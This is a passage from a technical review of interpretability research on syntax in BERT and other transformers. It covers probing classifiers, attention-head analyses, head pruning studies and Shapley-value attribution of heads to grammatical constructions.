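| Top phrases | 84.2 | 84.1 | 44.6 |
| Swapped words | 88.3 | 87.0 | 49.9 |
| Tense | 89.0 | 90.0 | 62.0 |
| Subject number | 88.2 | 88.1 | 66.2 |
| Object number | 83.4 | 82.2 | 61.1 |
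| Odd word | 65.1 | 65.2 | 49.9 |
| Swapped clauses | 74.6 | 78.7 | 49.8 |

The heads score higher on five tasks and the single layer on the other five, so the heads no longer have an advantage. Even when both studies test the same layer, BERT's last, Jawahar and colleagues report higher accuracy than the other study on all ten tasks, by 2 to 24 points.

The most likely cause is the probe. Jawahar and colleagues searched the toolkit's recommended settings for the best classifier, whereas Jo and Myaeng used logistic regression and tuned only its L2 penalty, so their probes probably missed much of the information in the hidden states. A better probe might also improve the heads' scores, so this doesn't prove that layers are as good as heads, but it leaves little evidence that heads are better.

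Comparing BERT with an untrained copy shows which results reflect learning. Jo and Myaeng report a rise from 58.0% to 95.0% on length, one of their largest gains, but a network with random weights reaches about 91% to 92% at almost any depth. In the upper layers, training makes length harder to predict. On word content, the untrained network is close to guessing, so the trained model's accuracy does reflect learning. Jo and Myaeng used neither an untrained model nor a control task, so their figures can't show this difference.

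Their method also measures each head only at the sentence marker. Suppose a head connects every verb to its object. Its output at the verb would contain information about the object, but its output at the marker could be almost uninformative, because the marker has no object. The head would then look weak in the heat map. Studies of attention weights can find such a head because they cover every word in the sentence.

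### What attention weights reveal

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated each of BERT-base's 144 attention heads as a classifier that needs no training. The prediction for a given word is the other word it attends to most. They checked these predictions against grammatical relations in newspaper text. Their baseline chose the word at whichever fixed distance worked best for each relation.

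| Relation | Best head (%) | Fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Verb and direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Verb and subject | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Words in a noun compound | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Some heads match a single relation very well, but no head is good at syntax in general. These figures need to be compared with a baseline, because the head for noun compounds has an accuracy of 70.4%, but choosing the next word does just as well.

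Another head connects words that refer to the same person or thing. It found a correct earlier mention in 65% of cases, compared with 52% for matching the main word of each mention and 69% for a small set of hand-written rules.

To measure what the heads know jointly, Clark and colleagues trained a probe on the attention weights of all 144. For words $i$ and $j$, it estimates the probability that $i$ governs $j$ in the syntax tree:

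$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\, \alpha_{ij}^k + u_k\, \alpha_{ji}^k\right)$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}^k$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $k$, and $w_k$ and $u_k$ are learned weights. A version that also uses static word vectors to adjust these weights for each pair of words found the correct governing word 77% of the time. Syntax is therefore much easier to recover from many heads together than from the best single head.

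#### Attention with nowhere to go

A large attention weight doesn't always mean that a head is transferring useful information. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention goes to the marker that separates two texts. Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to this marker when its function doesn't apply. In the head that connects objects to verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attend to the marker. From layer 5 upwards, small changes in the attention to the marker also have very little effect on BERT's predictions.

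The softmax helps to explain this behaviour, since a word's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no other word is relevant. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds a similar effect in a simplified mathematical model. With the ordinary softmax, heads that don't focus on the relevant token must focus on irrelevant ones. Two modified versions of the function reduce the problem and make the heads more specialised.

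#### Control tasks for heads

Attention-based methods can also rank heads highly for connecting words that often occur together, whether or not the words are grammatically related. *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces two controls for this. One makes the sentence ungrammatical by changing a word's form, as in "introduction legislation" for "introduced legislation". The other pairs a word with an unrelated word from the same sentence and labels them as if they were related. Heads that still connect the words in these cases are ranked lower.

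Without the controls, four ways of ranking BERT's heads agreed poorly, with rank correlations below 0.38. The controls raised the agreement by at least 0.10. The controls also raised the top five heads' accuracy at identifying relations between words that rarely occur together, by about 9 points in BERT and 4 in RoBERTa. This second result is more convincing because rankings can agree for reasons unrelated to grammar. A prediction counted as accurate if the correct word was among the three highest-scoring ones, a more lenient standard than Clark and colleagues used.

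### Removing heads

In 2019 two groups removed attention heads to test whether the model needs them, which neither attention weights nor probes on the heads' outputs can show. Their results seem to conflict.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set the outputs of attention heads to zero in trained models, without further training. In an English-to-French transformer, they removed each of the encoder's 96 heads, one at a time. Only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those improved it.

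Most heads are therefore dispensable as long as all the others remain. To remove many at once, Michel and colleagues gave each head $h$ a switch $\xi_h$, set to 1, and measured how strongly the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ responds to it:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

The switch multiplies the head's entire contribution, so rescaling the weights inside the head doesn't affect the score. *Same Function, Different Gradients* shows that rescaling can change rankings based on the gradients of the weights themselves.

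Michel and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring heads first. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT before performance dropped noticeably, but it fell sharply when they removed more. The attention from decoder to encoder was the most sensitive part. Reducing its last layer to a single head lowered the translation model's score by at least 13.5 BLEU points.

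Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more. They studied English-to-Russian translation with 48 encoder heads and multiplied each head output by a gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1. They then continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{48} \big(1 - P(g_i = 0)\big)$$

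A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the system's score by only 0.15 BLEU on news text. On film subtitles, a model with four heads stayed within 0.25 BLEU of the full model.

Retraining probably accounts for much of the difference between the studies. Voita and colleagues let the encoder adapt as heads were removed, so the remaining heads could take over their work. They kept the decoder fixed so that it could not also compensate. They showed how few heads an encoder can function with, while Michel and colleagues showed how many the finished model relies on. Masking and retraining differ in the same way in tests of neuron rankings.

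Voita and colleagues also checked what the surviving heads do. Before any pruning, they had identified three types:

- Positional heads put their largest weight on the neighbouring word at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads find a grammatical relation clearly more often than a baseline that uses the most common distance. On news text, the best head for direct objects was right in 78% of cases, compared with 41% for the baseline.
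- One head in the first layer focuses on rare words. In the subtitle model, it picked out the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained an uncommon one.

With only 17 heads left, all of these functions were still present, and the specialised heads were removed last. This is better evidence of their importance than a high score in a heat map, but it doesn't show that any particular head was irreplaceable in the original model, because several heads often handled the same grammatical relation.

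Theoretical work suggests why the same network can contain both specialised and dispensable heads. In the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, pruning could reduce the heads to about one for each hidden feature of the data without much loss. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that dividing a layer's capacity among several heads reduces interference between the relations it has to represent, but that very small heads can't represent them well. It also cites experiments with learned gates by Nam and colleagues (2025), in which a head's effect depends on the context and the other heads. If this holds generally, no list of heads and their functions can be complete.

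### Sharing the credit between heads

Removing attention heads one at a time can miss important heads when another head does the same job. Suppose a model judges 90% of sentences correctly with either or both of two such heads, but only 50% with neither. Removing just one leaves accuracy at 90%, so both heads seem useless.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by averaging over different orders. If the heads join the model one by one, the first of the two raises accuracy by 40 points and the second by none. Averaged over both orders, each head receives 20 points. In general, the value of head $h$ is its average contribution to performance $V$ when it joins a set $A$ of other heads:

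$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{A \in Q} \big(V(A \cup h) - V(A)\big)$$

$Q$ stands for the possible orders in which heads can join. An exact calculation is impossible with 144 heads, so researchers sample some of the orders.

Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, applied the method to BERT and RoBERTa with the 67 types of sentence pair in BLiMP. They first trained small adapters and a classifier to decide which of two sentences is grammatical. They then estimated the values of all 144 heads for each construction and grouped the constructions into ten clusters by which heads mattered.

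Six of the ten clusters largely matched across the two models, and many made linguistic sense. One contained restrictions on words such as "ever", which is wrong in "The truck has ever tipped over", and another contained rules for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". In RoBERTa, determiner-noun agreement and subject-verb agreement fell into the same cluster. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a similar overlap among single units in larger models.

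To test the clusters, Fekete and Bjerva removed the ten most valuable heads for one construction and measured the damage to the others. In three of the six shared clusters, the damage was significantly greater for constructions in the same cluster than for those outside it. This happened in only two of 125 random clusters.

The test result partly follows from how they formed the clusters. Constructions are grouped together because they depend on the same heads, so removing those heads should harm them together. The test confirms that the Shapley values predict damage, but the evidence for linguistic categories comes from which constructions fall into each cluster. That evidence is weaker for BERT, where a single cluster contains 25 of the 67 constructions, from nine areas of grammar.

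BERT's clusters are also less stable than RoBERTa's. Fekete and Bjerva compared repeated runs of the clustering with the clusters they report, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average score was 0.77 for RoBERTa and 0.50 for BERT. Random clusters scored about 0.28.

To save computation, Fekete and Bjerva stopped sampling once fewer than half of the heads remained, which may undervalue heads whose function many others duplicate. They themselves warn that setting a head to zero gives later layers inputs that those layers never received in training, so some of the damage may be unrelated to grammar.

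### Where the 2026 review locates syntax

In their review, Graichen and colleagues place syntax mostly in the middle layers and cite earlier surveys that found specialised heads and groups of neurons for at least some syntactic relations. Both points agree with the findings of Clark and colleagues, whose best heads for grammatical relations were mostly in layers 4 to 9 of BERT's 12.

Graichen and colleagues found 140 studies that examine a transformer's internal workings beyond simple probing, and 79% of them report clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. But when they divided the studies by method and grammatical phenomenon, the groups were too small and too varied to support any general account of the mechanisms. Of all the studies in the review, only 19% intervene in the model, as pruning does, while the rest observe it.

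They also noticed that probes recover syntactic information about equally often for every phenomenon, although the models' performance varies between phenomena. For example, transformers are better at agreement than at phenomena that involve both grammar and meaning. This further suggests that success in probing doesn't measure how well a model uses the information a probe can find.

Most of this work is observational, but the review describes a 2024 study by Javier Ferrando and Marta Costa-jussà that also intervened on the model. They identified a mechanism for subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B that operates in both English and Spanish. When they shifted the relevant activations for a Spanish sentence in the direction found for English, the model switched the predicted verb between singular and plural.
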